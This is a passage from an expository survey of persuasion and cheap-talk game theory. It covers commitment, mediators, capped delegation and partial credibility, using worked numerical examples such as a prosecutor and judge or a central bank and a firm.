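| Adviser's payoff if the programme fails | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Adviser's payoff if it works | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ministry's loss if the programme fails | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
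| Ministry's loss if it works | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The ministry prefers a pilot when the probability that the programme works is between 1/4 and 3/4. An adviser who has not committed to a reporting policy can still credibly say whether the programme works, because a lie would lead the ministry to take the action that is worst for the adviser. The ministry then loses nothing, and the adviser's average payoff is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

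No other cheap-talk equilibrium gives the adviser more. The ministry's beliefs average to 0.2, so at least one message leaves its belief at 0.2 or below, and the ministry then scraps the programme. The adviser must sometimes send that message when the programme fails. An adviser without commitment sends only the messages that are best for it, so its payoff is exactly 1 when the programme fails, and it can't exceed 2 when the programme works.

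An adviser that can commit would recommend a pilot for every programme that works and for three quarters of those that fail. Out of 100 programmes, it would recommend pilots for 20 that work and 60 that fail, so the ministry puts a recommended programme's probability of success at 1/4 and is just willing to run a pilot. The ministry scraps the other 20. Commitment raises the adviser's average payoff to 1.6, but it also raises the ministry's loss from 0 to 0.2, which is what the ministry would lose by scrapping every programme without advice.

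The gain from commitment also depends on which cheap-talk equilibrium it is compared with. At b = 0.1, commitment reduces each party's expected loss by 0.031 compared with the two-interval equilibrium and by 0.083 compared with babbling. A sender who fears being ignored therefore has an extra reason to commit.

### Who chooses the policy

So far the sender has chosen its own rule. If the receiver could choose it, she would require full disclosure, because more information never hurts a lone decision-maker who uses it rationally. The proof above does not cover this case, so the sender may lose, depending on its preferences.

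With a constant bias, the adviser and the decision-maker both want full disclosure, so it doesn't matter which of them chooses the policy. The prosecutor would rather choose it himself, but even imposed disclosure raises his conviction rate from 0 to 30 percent. The adviser to the ministry gets 1.2 under imposed disclosure, the same as under cheap talk. The sender with r = 0.4 does worse under imposed disclosure than under either cheap-talk equilibrium, so it has reason to resist.

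A regulator may care about both the sender's and the receiver's payoffs. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their method works for any objective, including social welfare or a weighted combination of the two payoffs that the parties reach by bargaining. Suppose the regulator minimizes the quadratic sender's loss plus w times the receiver's. Full disclosure is then best if w is above 1 − 2r. With r = 0.4 the threshold is 0.2, so a regulator who gives the receiver even a quarter of the sender's weight would require full disclosure, while the sender alone would disclose nothing.

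A duty to report every finding doesn't impose full disclosure if the sender can decide what to investigate. The prosecutor gets his 60 percent conviction rate even though he has to hand over all his results. The sender with r = 0.4 would comply by not investigating at all. To get full disclosure from either of them, the regulator has to specify the investigation as well as the report.

There are also arguments against letting the receiver demand everything. Melumad and Shibano suggest that the informed party's loss may help explain why laws and regulations limit what decision-makers can ask of others, and why some parties try to avoid communicating before a decision.

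### People on whom the reports are made

A report such as a grade or credit score affects the people it describes as well as the sender and receiver. Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, work out which combinations of payoffs a reporting policy can give to different types of people in a population. Each person's payoff depends on their type and on what an observer believes about it.

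The calculation has to account for how likely each type is to receive each message. If a policy produces a belief μ with overall probability p, a person of type θ faces that belief with probability p × μ(θ)/μ₀(θ), where μ₀(θ) is the type's share of the population. In the courtroom example, a 0.5 belief in guilt arises in 60 percent of cases. A guilty defendant faces it with probability 0.6 × 0.5/0.3 = 1, and an innocent one with probability 0.6 × 0.5/0.7 = 3/7.

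Doval and Smolin multiply each type's payoff at each belief by this ratio. They prove that a combination of payoffs is attainable if and only if it is an average of these adjusted payoffs over beliefs that average to the prior. With N types, 2N messages are enough to produce any attainable combination.

In one example, a marketplace tells a seller something about each consumer, and the seller then sets a price. Sixty percent of consumers are type L, who tend to value the product less, and the rest are type H. Without information, the seller charges 2, and the average consumer surplus is 0.6 for type H and 0.2 for type L.

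Suppose the marketplace gives the label "low" to every L consumer and to a random half of the H consumers. Three quarters of the people with that label are type L, so the seller is just willing to charge them 1. It charges everyone else 3. Average surplus rises to 0.7 for type H and 0.6 for type L, and by my calculation the seller's profit also rises, from 1.12 to 1.16 per consumer. However, the H consumers without the label now get no surplus, as every H consumer would under full disclosure.

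In another example, any disclosure hurts at least one type of consumer, according to Doval and Smolin. Consumers want a third party to be as unsure as possible about their type, and each loses (μ − 1/2)², where μ is the probability that the third party gives to type B. The share of type B is 0.3, so everyone loses 0.04 if nobody discloses anything. The prosecutor's rule, with type B in place of the guilty, would reduce type B's loss to zero but raise type A's to about 0.143.

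They also give a general test, which uses a hypothetical planner who maximizes a weighted sum of the types' payoffs. Every policy on the Pareto frontier, where no other policy would make all types better off, solves an ordinary persuasion problem for a planner with some set of weights. Some disclosure policy makes every type better off than silence if and only if, for every possible set of weights, the planner would gain from disclosing something.

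If a lender approves loans in proportion to an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, a reporting policy can shift approvals between applicants but can't change the average approval rate. Suppose half of the applicants always repay and half never do. Silence gives both groups an approval rate of 50 percent, while full disclosure gives those who repay 100 percent and those who don't 0 percent. Other policies lead to rates in between, but none can raise the rate for those who never repay above 50 percent. A lender who knows the policy may still misjudge some applicants, but on average a report can't make the truth about an applicant seem less likely than it did before.

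## Binding a mediator or the receiver instead of the sender

The two parties could also rely on a neutral mediator who follows a fixed rule for passing messages on, or the receiver could commit in advance to how she will respond. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares both arrangements with free talk in the uniform-quadratic case. Neither requires checking the sender's report against the state, but both leave the receiver with some loss, which binding disclosure would avoid.

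### Why a mediator adds noise

A mediator hears the sender's report, cannot verify it, and sends the receiver a message according to a rule that both parties know. The receiver then acts as she likes. The rule works only if the sender is willing to report honestly and the receiver is willing to act on the message. The mediator can help by adding noise to the message. Merely relaying the report or making it coarser achieves nothing, because the sender could do the same without help.

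Suppose b = 0.3, so a sender who talks freely conveys nothing. The mediator asks whether the state is below 2/15 (about 0.133). If the sender answers "below", the mediator passes on "low". If the sender answers "above", the mediator passes on "high" with probability 45/52 and "low" otherwise.

The receiver knows that "high" always comes from a state above 2/15, so she responds with the average of those states, 0.567. Almost half of the "low" messages also come from states above 2/15, so she responds to "low" with 0.3. When the state is exactly 2/15, the sender's ideal action is 0.433, halfway between the two responses, so the sender is indifferent between them. In every other state, the sender prefers to answer honestly.

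Without the noise, the receiver would respond to "low" with 0.067, and the sender would claim "above" in every state higher than 0.017. The noise makes "low" a less extreme message, so the sender is willing to send it. The noise also destroys some information, but the receiver's loss is still lower, at 0.070 instead of 0.083.

Blume and colleagues devised this rule, though they describe it as a faulty channel rather than a mediator. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who in 1991 described a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept it or it got lost. The sender and receiver can communicate this way even though reliable messages would convey nothing.

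At b = 0.1, very little noise is enough. In an example from Blume and colleagues, a random message replaces one message in 126, and the sender reports one of three intervals, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32. The sender uses nearly all the messages for the lowest interval, so a random message almost certainly looks like a report of that interval. One in six such reports is therefore an error, so the receiver responds to all of them with 0.10 instead of 0.02.

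Her loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 under cheap talk. The three intervals alone would have cut the loss by 0.0028. The errors reduce that gain by 0.0004, and her inability to recognise them reduces it by another 0.0015.

### The limit on mediation

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can reduce the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3 when b is at most 1/2.

1. The receiver responds freely to each message, so the sender's average loss over all states is V + b², as before.
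2. Honest reporting fixes how the sender's loss changes with the state. When the state rises slightly, the sender's best report is still about as good as any other, so its loss changes only because its ideal action has moved. The rate of change is 2(ω + b − ȳ), where ȳ is the average action in state ω.
3. Starting from L₀ and adding up these changes gives an average loss of L₀ + b − 2V. This step uses the facts that the average action is 1/2 and that the average of ωȳ is 1/3 − V.
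4. Setting the two expressions for the sender's average loss equal gives V = [b(1 − b) + L₀]/3.

Since L₀ cannot be negative, V is lowest when a sender who sees a state of 0 gets its ideal action, b. This happens in both examples above, where the lowest message leads to an action of 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If b is above 1/2, a mediator cannot convey anything useful.

The equation also holds for cheap talk without a mediator, which explains why mediation helps so little. At b = 0.1, a free sender who sees a state of 0 gets an action of 0.15 instead of its ideal of 0.10, so L₀ is 0.0025. A mediator can remove only this term, which reduces the receiver's loss by a third of L₀, or about 0.0008. At b = 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, L₀ is already zero in the finest cheap-talk equilibrium, so a mediator cannot help.

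When b is at most 1/8, Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds of conversation can reach the same limit as a mediator, using a scheme by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. At b = 0.1, the sender first says whether the state is below 0.2. If it is, the receiver chooses 0.1. If it isn't, the two hold a lottery that neither can rig, for example by naming numbers simultaneously and adding them. With probability 4/9, the conversation ends there and the receiver chooses 0.6. Otherwise, the sender also says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

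The risk that the conversation will end early keeps the sender honest in the first round. A sender who sees a state of 0.2 is indifferent between getting 0.1 for sure and the lottery. When b is between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation of finite length does as well as the best mediator.

### Letting the sender choose, up to a cap

The receiver can also bind herself. In *capped delegation*, she lets the sender choose any action up to a limit and promises not to overrule the choice. Tariff ceilings in trade agreements work this way, since each government sets its own tariffs below the ceiling.

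Bengt Holmström studied this kind of delegation in his 1977 dissertation, and Melumad and Shibano found the best rule for the uniform-quadratic case among rules that do not randomize. For b up to 1/2, the best cap is 1 − b. The sender takes its ideal action, ω + b, unless that exceeds the cap. A cap of c therefore binds in states above c − b, and the receiver wants c to equal the average of those states, (1 + c − b)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

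Her loss has two parts:

- In states up to 1 − 2b, the action is b too high for her. This contributes b²(1 − 2b).
- In higher states, the action stays at 1 − b while the state rises from 1 − 2b to 1. Her error runs evenly from b to −b, which contributes 2b³/3.

The total is b² − 4b³/3. The sender loses nothing in the lower states. In the higher states, the action falls short of the sender's ideal by an amount that grows from 0 to 2b, so the sender's average loss over all states is 8b³/3.

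Goltsman and colleagues prove that noise does not help here, although it helps a mediator. If the receiver wanted to lower the action slightly in the lowest states, she would have to make higher actions riskier to stop the sender from asking for more, and that risk would apply in every higher state as well. At b = 0.1, her loss from the added risk would be at least six times her gain.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study the problem for more general preferences. They find that it is best to let the agent choose freely within an interval when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

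The receiver's promise is as hard to keep as the sender's. At b = 0.1, a sender who chooses 0.4 reveals that the state is 0.3, and the receiver would then prefer to choose 0.3 herself. This temptation arises in 80 percent of states, and giving in would reduce her loss by 0.01 each time, about as much as a sender bound to full disclosure could reduce its own loss by exaggerating. If the sender expects her to give in, its choice of action becomes an ordinary cheap-talk message. In practice, however, the sender can see whether she has overruled it, whereas a receiver may be unable to recognise a single false report.

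### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Receiver's loss, b = 0.1 | Sender's loss, b = 0.1 | Receiver's loss, b = 0.3 | Sender's loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, finest equilibrium | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0833 | 0.1733 |
| Best mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0400 | 0.0700 | 0.1600 |
| Capped delegation | 0.0087 | 0.0027 | 0.0540 | 0.0720 |
| Committed full disclosure | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0900 |

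The receiver's ranking is the same at every bias below 1/2, with disclosure first and delegation second. The sender ranks delegation first at both biases in the table.

The sender can do better under delegation than under its own best reporting policy because delegation raises the average action, which no reporting policy can do. At b = 0.1, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.58, which recovers most of the sender's loss from the bias.

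At either bias, each party would rather commit than rely on cheap talk, but would prefer that the other commit instead. A sender who expects the receiver to delegate therefore has a reason to wait before promising disclosure, and a receiver who expects that promise has a reason not to delegate. If both wait, they are left with cheap talk, the worst outcome in the table for both.

The conflict disappears when the bias is large. The sender loses 8b³/3 under delegation and b² under disclosure, so it prefers disclosure once b exceeds 3/8. At b = 0.4, the sender loses 0.171 under delegation, because the cap is so restrictive, and 0.160 under disclosure. Above b = 1/2, the receiver would not delegate, but the sender would still gain from binding itself. An adviser with a large bias should therefore be more willing to accept a disclosure rule than one with a mild bias, who can hope for discretion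 instead.

At a smaller bias of b = 0.1, moving from delegation to disclosure lowers the receiver's loss by 0.0087 and raises the sender's by 0.0073. If these losses are in money and the parties can make payments, the receiver can compensate the sender and still gain. Goltsman and colleagues rule out payments in their model.

Both parties gain equally from using a mediator instead of cheap talk, so both would always accept one, but when the bias is small, the gain may not cover the mediator's fee.

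### When a mediator matches full commitment

A mediator's rule is as binding as a committed reporting policy, but it acts on the sender's unverified claims rather than on the true state. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2023) study senders whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. They prove that if commitment gives such a sender a higher payoff than cheap talk, even the best mediator gives the sender less than full commitment would.

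In the simplest case, the prosecutor will report honestly to a mediator only if both reports lead to conviction equally often. But then convicted defendants would be no more likely to be guilty than the rest, so the judge would never convict, and the mediator would help the prosecutor no more than cheap talk does.

In other cases, a mediator closes part of the gap. Corrao and Dai describe a seller on an online platform whose product, such as a piece of software, suits either general users or specialists. There are two general buyers and one specialist, the price is fixed, and the seller wants as many sales as possible. A specialist buys if the probability that the product is for specialists is at least 1/3, and a general user buys if it is at most 2/3. All three therefore buy when the product's type is uncertain enough. Suppose that the prior probability of a specialist product is 0.2. The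 best rules then work out as follows:

| Arrangement | If the product is for specialists | If it is for general users | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | – | – | 2 |
| Platform relies on the seller's report | "Unclear" 2/3 of the time, otherwise "specialist" | "Unclear" 1/3 of the time, otherwise "general" | 2.33 |
| Platform verifies the product | Always "unclear" | "Unclear" half the time, otherwise "general" | 2.6 |

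Both general users buy after "general", only the specialist buys after "specialist", and all three buy after "unclear". If the platform used the third row's rule without verifying the product, the seller would always claim to have a specialist product and expect three sales. Under the second row's rule, the platform sometimes sends "specialist", which brings only one sale. Either claim then leads to 2.33 sales on average, so the seller is willing to tell the truth. The platform sends "specialist" only to keep the seller truthful, and would never send it if it could verify the product.

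The proof of the general result starts from any honest mediated outcome. Every report must give the sender the same expected payoff, so the sender's payoff cannot be correlated with the receiver's beliefs. Suppose messages with above-average payoffs become slightly more frequent and those with below-average payoffs slightly rarer, in proportion to their difference from the average. The receiver's beliefs still average to the prior because they are uncorrelated with the payoffs, so a committed sender could produce this new distribution and would get a higher payoff from it. The mediated outcome can therefore match the best committed policy only if every message gives the sender the same payoff, in which case the sender could have achieved it by cheap talk.

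Corrao and Dai suggest thinking of the mediator as a *smart contract*, a program that runs automatically and nobody can alter. The value of verification is then what the sender would pay to connect the program to a data source that confirms its inputs. Fixing the program in advance does not by itself give the sender the benefits of a committed reporting policy.

The theorem does not cover the uniform-quadratic sender, whose favourite action depends on the state, although a mediator does worse than full commitment there too. The result can fail for other senders whose favourite action depends on the state. Corrao and Dai construct a two-state example in which a mediator achieves the full-commitment payoff and cheap talk does not. The sender in their example ranks the messages differently in the two states, which lets the mediator obtain honest reports. The result can also fail when the mediator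 speaks privately to several receivers, since a report that improves the sender's position with one can harm it with another.

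## How much commitment is enough when it can fail

So far, each sender has been either fully bound to its reporting policy or free to say anything. Most real commitments lie somewhere in between. A central bank, for example, may follow its published method most of the time but give in when the government leans on it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, describe such cases with one number, the *credibility* χ (the Greek letter chi), and a game in four steps:

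1. The sender publicly announces a reporting policy, the official report.
2. Nature draws the state.
3. With probability χ, the official report produces the message. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and secretly picks any message it likes.
4. The receiver sees the message, but not where it came from, and acts.

The game is Bayesian persuasion when χ is 1 and cheap talk when χ is 0. In the basic version, both parties know χ, it is the same in every state, and the sender cares only about the receiver's action.

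### The prosecutor's threshold

If the judge convicts defendants labeled "guilty", a prosecutor who can interfere with the report will always choose that label. The judge knows this, so the official report has to apply the label more strictly to compensate.

As before, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and all of them get the label "guilty", so the judge convicts on it only if at most 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, or 3/7, share it. Let q be the rate at which the official report labels innocent defendants "guilty". Including interference, an innocent defendant gets the label with probability χq + (1 − χ). Setting this equal to 3/7 gives

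q = 1 − 4/(7χ).

| Credibility χ | Official mislabelling rate q | Innocent labelled "guilty" by the official report | Innocent labelled "guilty" by interference | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 16 | 14 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2 | 28 | 60 |
| 4/7 (0.571) | 0% | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 35 | 0 |

As χ falls, errors from interference replace the official report's deliberate errors one for one, so the conviction rate stays at 60 percent. At χ = 4/7, the official report is completely honest. Below that, even with an honest official report, a "guilty" report leaves the judge's belief in guilt below 0.5, so she acquits everyone.

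The same steps work for other priors and standards of proof. If the prior probability of guilt is p and the judge convicts at a belief of t or more, with t above p, the prosecutor needs

χ ≥ (t − p)/(t(1 − p)).

With p = 0.3, the required credibility rises from 0.57 at t = 0.5 to 0.89 at t = 0.8 and 0.996 at t = 0.99, so the chance of interference must be close to zero when the judge is very demanding.

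The prosecutor also needs to know χ accurately if he wants all 60 convictions. Suppose he sets q for χ = 0.8, but χ is 0.78 and the judge knows it. The label "guilty" then covers 31 innocent defendants instead of 30, and she acquits everyone. An honest official report is safer, because the judge convicts everyone labelled "guilty" as long as χ is at least 4/7. It yields 44 convictions at χ = 0.8 and 58 at χ = 0.6, so the prosecutor gives up 16 convictions at the higher credibility but only 2 at the lower.

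### A bank under pressure

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's reports at any level of χ, but Lipnowski and colleagues' main example shows that a receiver can do better when the sender is less credible.

A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the leader asks the central bank to report on it.

| Investment | Leader's payoff | Firm's profit if the economy is good | Firm's profit if it is bad |
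|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Small | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes a large investment if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small one if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none if it is below 1/4. Without a report, it makes a small investment and expects a profit of 1/4.

If the bank is fully credible, the leader does best with a report that is "good" in 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones. The firm invests 2 after "good" and 1 after "bad", or 3/2 on average. Its expected profit is still 1/4.

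Now suppose χ = 2/3. If the leader kept the same report and said "good" whenever she could interfere, "good" would raise the firm's belief only to 0.625, too low for a large investment. So she commissions a report that reveals the state. The firm then hears "good" in every good economy and in a third of the bad ones, so its belief after "good" is exactly 3/4. It invests 2 in two thirds of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 4/3. Its expected profit rises to 1/3 because the bank now sometimes tells it not to invest.

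Between these two cases, the leader needs three messages. At χ = 0.7, the reports in 100 cases are as follows:

| Message | Good economies | Bad economies | Firm's belief that the economy is good | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High", from the official report | 30 | 0 | 3/4 | 2 |
| "High", from interference | 15 | 15 | 3/4 | 2 |
| "Medium" | 5 | 15 | 1/4 | 1 |
| "Low" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The firm can't tell the two kinds of "high" apart, so it has the same belief after both. If it knew a "high" came from the official report, it would be certain the economy was good.

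The leader's best payoff is 3/2 when χ is at least 3/4, and 2χ when χ is between 2/3 and 3/4. Below 2/3 it drops to 1, because even a fully revealing report can no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment. The firm's profit is 1/4 when χ is above 3/4, 1 − χ when χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, and 1/4 when χ is below 2/3. The firm therefore does best when the bank's credibility is exactly 2/3, since any further loss of independence would make the reports useless to it.

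Lipnowski and colleagues call the firm's gain "productive mistrust". It can occur when, under full credibility, the sender's bad news hides something useful. The bank's "bad" leaves the firm with a belief of 1/4, so the leader can make "good" more believable by having the bank reveal some bad economies outright. The prosecutor's "innocent" already proves innocence, so he has nothing more to reveal. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, barring coincidental payoffs, if the sender's bad news hides information in this way, some fall in χ makes the receiver strictly better off at some prior. They do not show this for every prior or every fall in χ. The firm would still gain most from a fully credible and fully revealing report, which would give it an expected profit of 1/2.

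### The capped value function

The general solution combines the graphs for cheap talk and commitment. Let v be the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's belief. A message is *favoured* if the sender chooses it when interfering. The other messages come only from the official report. Let k be their total probability, β the receiver's average belief after them, and γ the receiver's average belief after the favoured ones.

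As in cheap talk, all favoured messages must give the sender the same payoff, which is at most v̄(γ), the value of the quasiconcave envelope at γ.

No other message can give the sender more than this, or an interfering sender would switch to it. To account for this limit, replace every value of v above v̄(γ) with v̄(γ) itself, and then take the concavification of this *capped value function*. Its height at β, written C(β), is the most the sender can get on average from the other messages. The sender's best payoff is the highest value of

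k·C(β) + (1 − k)·v̄(γ)

subject to two constraints:

- kβ + (1 − k)γ = μ₀, so that beliefs average to the prior.
- (1 − k)γ(ω) ≥ (1 − χ)μ₀(ω) in every state ω, because the favoured messages must include all the interference.

In the prosecutor example, γ is a 0.5 belief in guilt, β is zero and k is 0.4. For innocent defendants, the second constraint is 0.6 × 0.5 ≥ (1 − χ) × 0.7, which again gives χ ≥ 4/7.

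The cap matters when the official report could otherwise include a message that is too attractive. The working-paper version of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2019) adds a very large investment, worth 10 to the leader, which the firm makes only if it is certain that the economy is good. With χ = 1, the leader reveals the state and gets 5 on average. With any lower χ, she would send a message that led to this investment whenever she interfered, even in a bad economy, so the firm could never be certain. With the payoffs in the table above, her best payoff drops from 5 to 3/2 as soon as χ falls below 1.

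### How far to trust the full-commitment result

Raising χ never lowers the sender's best payoff, because a more credible official report can be randomized to imitate the interference it replaces. Lowering χ slightly can make that payoff drop abruptly, as it does for the prosecutor at χ = 4/7 and the leader at χ = 2/3. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, such a drop occurs at some prior and some χ whenever commitment is valuable.

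The sender's payoff rarely collapses as soon as χ falls below 1. Such a collapse requires a receiver who takes the sender's favourite action only after ruling out some state, as in the example of the very large investment. Otherwise, the sender's payoff stays close to the full-commitment payoff if χ is close enough to 1. The theorem doesn't specify how close χ must be, and in the example of the judge who requires 99 percent certainty, it must be very close.

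These results also assume that the sender gets its favourite equilibrium. Suppose χ = 0.6, the official report is honest and the judge never convicts. No message helps an interfering prosecutor, so he is willing to say "guilty" only for innocent defendants and "innocent" only for guilty ones. The judge then hears "guilty" for 18 guilty defendants and 28 innocent ones, and is right to acquit. This behaviour is perverse, but it is an equilibrium, and one with no convictions exists whenever χ is 0.7 or less.

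When χ is above 0.7, the prosecutor can rule out this outcome by setting q low enough that, even if he interfered in this perverse way, just over half of the defendants labelled "guilty" would be guilty. The judge then always convicts on that label, so the prosecutor uses it whenever he interferes. This rule guarantees him a conviction rate just under 30 + 30χ percent, or about 54 percent at χ = 0.8 and 57 percent at χ = 0.9. A prosecutor who can't count on the judge's goodwill should therefore treat 0.7, rather than 4/7, as the minimum.

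Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove a general version of this guarantee in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*. If the sender cares only about the action and there are finitely many states and actions, even the sender's worst equilibrium payoff approaches the full-commitment payoff as χ approaches 1, for almost all receiver payoffs.

In one counterexample, a judge can sentence a murderer to life in prison or death and considers the two equally just. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.25. His usual reporting rule leads to a conviction in half of all cases. It gives him 0.5 on average if the judge always sentences those convicted to life in prison, and −0.5 if she always sentences them to death. No evidence would make her strictly prefer a life sentence to a death sentence, so he can't protect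 himself by giving her a little more information than she needs to convict.

### Credibility in the right states

Protecting the report from the prosecutor's interference matters only when the defendant is innocent, because he would say "guilty" for a guilty defendant anyway. An institution that protected the report in 4/7 of innocent cases and in no guilty ones would preserve all 60 convictions, with an average credibility of only 0.4.

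The difference can be larger when the state is continuous. In the earlier example, where the receiver acts if its estimate is at least 0.7, a fully committed sender pools every state above 0.4. If χ is the same in every state, interference adds very low states to the pool, so the sender has to raise the cutoff. The receiver acts 60 percent of the time under full commitment, 56 percent at χ = 0.9, and 46 percent at χ = 0.82. It never acts when χ is below 40/49 (about 0.816).

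If the sender can't interfere in states below 0.4 but can always interfere above it, the receiver acts 60 percent of the time, as under full commitment, even though average credibility is again only 0.4. Lipnowski and colleagues find that the sender always chooses an institution of this form if it can buy credibility state by state at a cost that depends on the average, and the receivers' thresholds have a single-peaked distribution. The sender wants to commit in advance to revealing low states but would later like to hide them.

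When the sender pays for credibility, small changes in the cost no longer cause a collapse, because the sender can adjust how much credibility it buys and where. A higher cost can also help the receiver. In the central-bank example, suppose an average credibility of k costs the leader λk²/2. As λ rises from 2 to 3, she reduces k from 1/2 to 1/3, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

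Uncertainty about the receiver's threshold can also prevent an abrupt drop in the sender's payoff as commitment weakens. In the earlier S-shaped example with a private outside option, the sender's best payoff is 0.526 under full commitment and 0.500 under cheap talk. At χ = 0.5, the cutoff in the best official report rises from 0.25 to 0.36, and the sender still gets 0.515, which keeps more than half of the gain from full commitment. The official report reveals more states, but the receiver's average gain falls from 0.127 to 0.110, so mistrust is not productive here.

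### Partial commitment with a constant bias

In the uniform-quadratic case, the sender cares about the state as well as the action. Lipnowski and colleagues report in their published article that Daehong Min studied such senders in 2021, building on Blume and colleagues' work on noisy talk. Min found that a higher chance of commitment, χ, never hurts the sender, and that in the uniform-quadratic case, some chance of commitment makes both parties strictly better off than cheap talk does.

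The sender and receiver both gain because the sender's average loss still equals the receiver's loss plus b², whether the message comes from the official report or from interference. Only full commitment reduces the receiver's loss to zero, since a sender who can sometimes interfere will sometimes exaggerate.

The size of the gain is easy to calculate if b is 1 or more. A sender with such a large bias always wants the highest action it can get. Its best official report states exactly where ω lies up to a cutoff c and says "high" above it, and an interfering sender always says "high". The receiver responds to "high" with the average of the states behind it,

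(1 − χc²)/(2(1 − χc)).

This response must be at least c, or an interfering sender would claim a state just below the cutoff instead. A higher cutoff reveals more, so the best one makes the two equal, which gives

c = 1/(1 + √(1 − χ)).

The receiver's loss is then (1 − χ)c²/3.

| Credibility χ | Cutoff c | Receiver's loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0833 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.0572 | 0.239 |
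| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.0192 | 0.139 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.0028 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This sender's payoff never drops suddenly as credibility falls, but the last few percentage points of credibility matter a lot to the receiver. Even if the sender can interfere in only 1 of 100 cases, the receiver's typical error is about 5 percent of the range.

Even a small amount of commitment can help if the sender uses it to add noise. Suppose b = 0.3 and χ is 7/52, or about 0.13. The official report is "low" in every state, so it contains no information. When the commitment fails, the sender chooses freely between "low" and "high". The messages then work like the noisy mediator's in the previous section, and the receiver's loss again falls from 0.083 to 0.070.

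### What χ does not measure

Credibility is the probability that the sender *cannot* interfere. It differs from a random error rate because random errors don't favour the sender. To see the difference, suppose a coin toss sometimes replaces the prosecutor's official report, and he chooses the best official rule given this risk.

| How often something replaces the official report | Convictions if the prosecutor chooses the message | Convictions if a coin toss does |
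|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 54% |
| 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 50% | 0% | 45% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

Random errors reduce the conviction rate from the start, because they clear some guilty defendants. But the judge continues to convict on "guilty" until coin tosses replace 60 percent of reports, whereas interference makes the label worthless at 43 percent. A designer who treated a measured error rate of 50 percent as χ = 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the reports were useless. I think it is more dangerous to assume that an instrument has a χ of 0.99 because it is 99 percent accurate in tests, when its owner can change the result whenever it matters.

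An auditor can't infer χ from the accuracy of past reports either, because 30 of 100 reports are false whether χ is 1, 0.8 or 0.6. At χ = 0.8, the prosecutor can interfere in 20 of the 100 cases, but this changes only 10 reports, because six of those defendants are guilty and the official report would have mislabelled four of the other 14 anyway. To estimate χ, the auditor has to compare individual messages with what the announced policy would have produced, or find out who was able to change them.

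Commitment can also fail in ways that don't fit the model. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender may be unable to run any experiment. It can sometimes still get its full-commitment payoff, but a sender that cares only about the action can do so only if, under the full-commitment solution, disclosing nothing leads to the action that is worst for it. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that carries out the announced experiment but can then secretly run more and disclose only some of the results. They show that the sender can't get its full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium if selective disclosure would benefit it after its best experiment and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments it can run. Guaranteeing that nobody altered the official result doesn't help here, because every result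 the sender discloses may be genuine.

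## Audits, verifiable results and reputation in place of a binding promise

Few advisers can bind themselves to a reporting rule, and fewer still can prove that they followed it. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, argues that models with commitment have become more popular than their usefulness warrants. He finds the assumption of commitment hard to justify for most conversations between people, and doubts that campaigning politicians could resist exaggerating if it won them votes. Between 2012 and 2021, yearly Google Scholar hits for "Bayesian persuasion" rose from almost none to nearly as many as for "costly signaling", but almost all the papers he found this way were theoretical. He challenges supporters of these models to name a clear and widely useful insight from them.

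Little accepts the assumption of commitment when the sender sets up a lasting institution, such as general guidance to state media, or commissions a study whose result the receiver is sure to see. He also notes that many papers derive the same behaviour without a promise, for example from repeated dealings. He warns that these results make commitment a convenient shorthand but don't show that it explains persuasion in the real world. The details of each substitute therefore matter, especially what the receiver must be able to observe.

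### Checking how often each message appears

Outsiders rarely see how a university grades its students, but they can often see how many students get an A. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study how much such a check can achieve. The sender announces a policy and can then tamper with it in any way that leaves the overall frequency of each message unchanged. They call a policy credible if no such tampering would benefit the sender, given how the receiver responds to each message. Unlike the χ of the previous section, this kind of audit does not protect any individual message from tampering.

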